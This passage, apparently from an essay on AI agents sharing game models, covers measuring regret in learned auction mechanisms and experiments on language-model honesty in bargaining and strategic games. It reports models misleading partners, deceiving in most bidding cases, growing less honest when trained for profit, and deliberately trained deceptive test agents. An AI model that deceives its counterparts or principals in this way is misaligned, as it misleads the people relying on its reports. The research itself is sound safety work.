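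Rare disasters require a much longer test. If a clash is worth −1,000 and the cut-off is 4.99, honest pairs refuse in only 0.04 per cent of encounters. About two in three tests of 1,000 encounters would contain no refusals and give an average near 2, when the true average is 1.79. Designers can simulate more encounters in which the readings lie far apart, then weight the results by how often such encounters really occur.

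An agent can also do badly for its designer without anyone lying. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures of control, in which an agent doesn't act as the person it represents would want, from failures of cooperation between agents. In their example, a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic route along the beach. An agent with such a fault would sincerely report the wrong payoffs, so the test should measure payoffs by the designers' values, not the agents'. The paper also shows that fixing control isn't enough. Even when each agent serves its own side perfectly, a game's only equilibrium can leave the people represented with a total payoff arbitrarily far below the best possible.

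### Training the rules against the liar

Once designers can train a liar, they can also train the rules to resist it. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, did this for auctions with a system called RegretNet. One neural network takes the bids and decides who gets which items, and another decides what each bidder pays. A bidder's regret is the most it could have gained by misreporting its values while the other bids stayed the same. Training looks for the auction with the highest revenue whose average regret is zero:

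1. The system samples a batch of true values for the bidders.
2. For each bidder, it starts from some false report and adjusts it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff.
3. It changes the two networks to raise revenue and to reduce what the bidders gain from the false reports it has found.
4. Every so often, it increases the penalty on any regret that remains.

In their smaller experiments, Dütting and colleagues reached an average regret below 0.001. With two bidders and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from two earlier families. With one bidder and two items, it earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 earned by the best auction in which lying never pays off. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remains.

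This measure is stricter than the trained-liar test because it lets the liar see the other reports before it chooses its own. In Chicken with a cut-off of 2.68, a liar that knew its honest partner's reading would gain 1.16 on average instead of 0.88.

Designers could apply the method to game models by training a network that takes two reports and returns a probability for each outcome and for a refusal. They would maximise the agents' total payoff instead of revenue. Participation would be harder to guarantee than in an auction, where RegretNet never charges a bidder more than the reported value of what it wins, because a bargaining agent compares the result with its default, which may be private. Zero regret would also be too strict without payments, because in Chicken it would leave the designers with something like a coin toss. They would have to decide how much regret to accept in return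 for better choices.

### When the search misses the best lie

The largest gain found in a search for profitable lies is only a lower bound on how exploitable the procedure is, because a better search might find a more profitable lie. For the same reason, a search that finds no profitable lie is only weak evidence that none exists.

To test their auctions, Dütting and colleagues searched for each bidder's most profitable lie. They tried 1,000 random starting points, improved each over 2,000 steps and kept the best result. They also proved that if regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, is low on a large enough training sample, it is also low on fresh samples from the same distribution. But a search that misses the best lie can underestimate regret, and the theorem doesn't correct for that error.

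Later systems often searched less thoroughly for profitable lies. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, retested several of them with a better search. The results below are for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1.

| System | Regret with its original search | Regret with the better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
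| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's original test used one starting point per bidder and missed about 99 per cent of the regret that the better search found. RegretFormer had the highest revenue but was thus also by far the easiest system to exploit. Designers who choose the procedure with the best results and a low measured gain from lying may likewise be choosing the one whose weaknesses their search is worst at finding.

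The better search, by You and colleagues, first finds the most profitable lie about each item separately, then uses these lies, alone and combined, as starting points for a search over all items at once. With five bidders and ten items, this took 1.19 hours on ALGnet, while an intensive random search took 216.9 hours to find almost the same regret. Designers could do the same with game models by first changing one payoff or probability at a time. But You and colleagues warn that adding up single-item lies can badly underestimate regret when items interact strongly. The entries of a game model usually interact this way, because an equilibrium depends on several payoffs together.

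Small networks can be checked exactly. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can cover every possible report to a suitable network. If the check finds a profitable lie, the designers can add that lie to the training and try again. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for a set of ten auctions. A procedure that merges and solves large stochastic games would be far harder to check this way.

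### How language-model agents handle private information

No published experiment seems to have had AI agents report full game models to each other, merge them and act on the result. The closest evidence comes from language models that bargain with a few private numbers or submit preferences to a central mechanism.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal always benefited both. In each of up to six rounds, the two agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played 320 games, 80 under each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither knew the other's.

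GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). When only one agent knew both limits, that agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning it mostly misled its partner without stating a plain falsehood. This didn't help the informed agent. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the seller got 29 per cent of the gains from trade and the buyer got 70 per cent. The uninformed agent tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed one conceded.

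Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents to maximise profit, which made them better at bargaining and less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, bargaining became more aggressive and favoured the seller, and total gains fell below those of untrained agents. Designers who test a procedure only with untrained models could therefore conclude that lying is unprofitable when a trained agent would profit well from it.

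Other experiments also suggest that a model prompted to bargain makes a weak test opponent:

- In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models that correctly understood the other side's preferences didn't reliably gain an advantage from them.
- In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived in more than 84 per cent of cases by default. Permission to deceive made them do so more, but they didn't win more often.
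- *PieArena* (2026) measured lie rates from 11 per cent for Grok 4 to 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in realistic negotiations. Grok 4 still negotiated competitively.
- In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers who expected high demand could gain by posing as buyers who expected low demand. Their average rate of doing so was only 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for low-demand buyers posing as high-demand ones.

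These rates come from different tasks and definitions of a lie, so the figures can't be compared directly.

Models that report to a central mechanism may be more honest than people. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) asked agents to rank possible partners in settings such as school admissions, and a rule then used the rankings to match them. Under two of the rules tested, the agents were honest substantially more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But their honesty didn't closely follow their incentives. Top trading cycles, a rule under which lying never helps, didn't always produce more honesty than a rule under which lying sometimes can. An honest report from such an agent may reflect how its developer trained it, so it is poor evidence that the procedure would work with an agent trained to win.

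### What explicit payoffs do to behaviour

The agents also have to act well once they share a game model. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios about high-stakes risks, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of a standard two-player game, and 379 of them are versions of Chicken. Each model usually played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the largest total payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios, and both sides yielded in 77 per cent of the Chicken scenarios.

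When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models' choices became more self-interested. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma (where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does), equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points. Choices that favored the largest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. The effect varied widely between models, and some hardly changed. Collaborative game specification requires writing the payoffs down, so designers need to test whether this makes their own agents more aggressive, particularly when a merge fails.

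Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of improving the outcome on six of the models. The most successful, a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player, raised the share of choices consistent with the largest total payoff by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 per cent. This supports using a coordinator to carry out a solution, but the mediator didn't ask for private information, so the players had no chance to lie to it.

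In Chicken, the share of games in which both sides went straight and crashed rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and to 38 per cent with contracts. The models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. An agreed plan therefore has to make clear which agent yields, and designers should count clashes after successful merges as well as after refusals.

### Failures that the test can miss

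A procedure can pass every test for profitable lies and still do harm, partly because the agents may meet different environments after deployment than they did in training. Clifton's equilibrium assumes that the training and deployment environments match, and he suggests the more modest goal of policies that perform well by whatever standard each designer already uses for encounters between agents. A rise in the refusal rate can be a warning that honest errors are larger than expected, and designers could then pause the procedure and reset the cut-off. They would get no such warning in a single high-stakes encounter, so they should hold back some types of environment from training and test the procedure on them beforehand.

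Two honest agents may also share the same mistake. Their reports match, so they don't trigger a cut-off. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate how often a warning system falsely detects a nuclear launch, and so put their weapons on sensitive triggers. Suppose the sensitive triggers save each side 1 a year, and each would lose 10,000 in a false alarm. If both agents put the yearly chance of a false alarm at one in a million, each expects to lose 0.01 a year and accepts the arrangement. If the chance is really one in a thousand, each side loses 10 a year on average. A shared error usually shows up as payoffs that keep differing from the merged game's predictions, but here the first clear sign could be the catastrophe. Designers can recalculate the solution with much higher false-alarm rates and reject it if a plausible error would make it disastrous.

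Even a correct merged game may have conflict in its equilibrium. Clifton points to the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, in which states fight because they won't reveal how strong they are or can't credibly promise not to attack first. In the territorial dispute described earlier, two agents that agreed on every detail of the model would still go to war a quarter of the time. This failure is easier to detect than a shared mistake, because the agents can calculate the chance of conflict before they act. They could agree to reject any solution where that chance exceeds some limit, but they would then need a better alternative, such as a disclosure agreement or a milder form of conflict.

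Clifton's remaining worry is that the training could change how an agent behaves outside bargaining. To take part, an agent has to learn to describe the world, state what it values and find the actions that maximise it. It might start to use those skills everywhere, and AI safety researchers have long regarded agents that maximise a fixed goal as dangerous. The worry is more credible because the bargainers trained for profit became less honest and the models became more selfish when they saw payoffs, although both experiments measured behaviour only in strategic tasks.

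Designers can check whether the training changes the agent's behavior on unrelated tasks by comparing copies with and without it. Clifton proposes that the training should preserve the agent's alignment and other useful properties, such as myopia (pursuing only short-term results), but he doesn't propose a method for this. He adds that preserving traits that make disastrous bargaining failures less likely could help even if alignment fails. Designers should also keep the trained liar separate from the agent they deploy, because they have deliberately made it good at deception.
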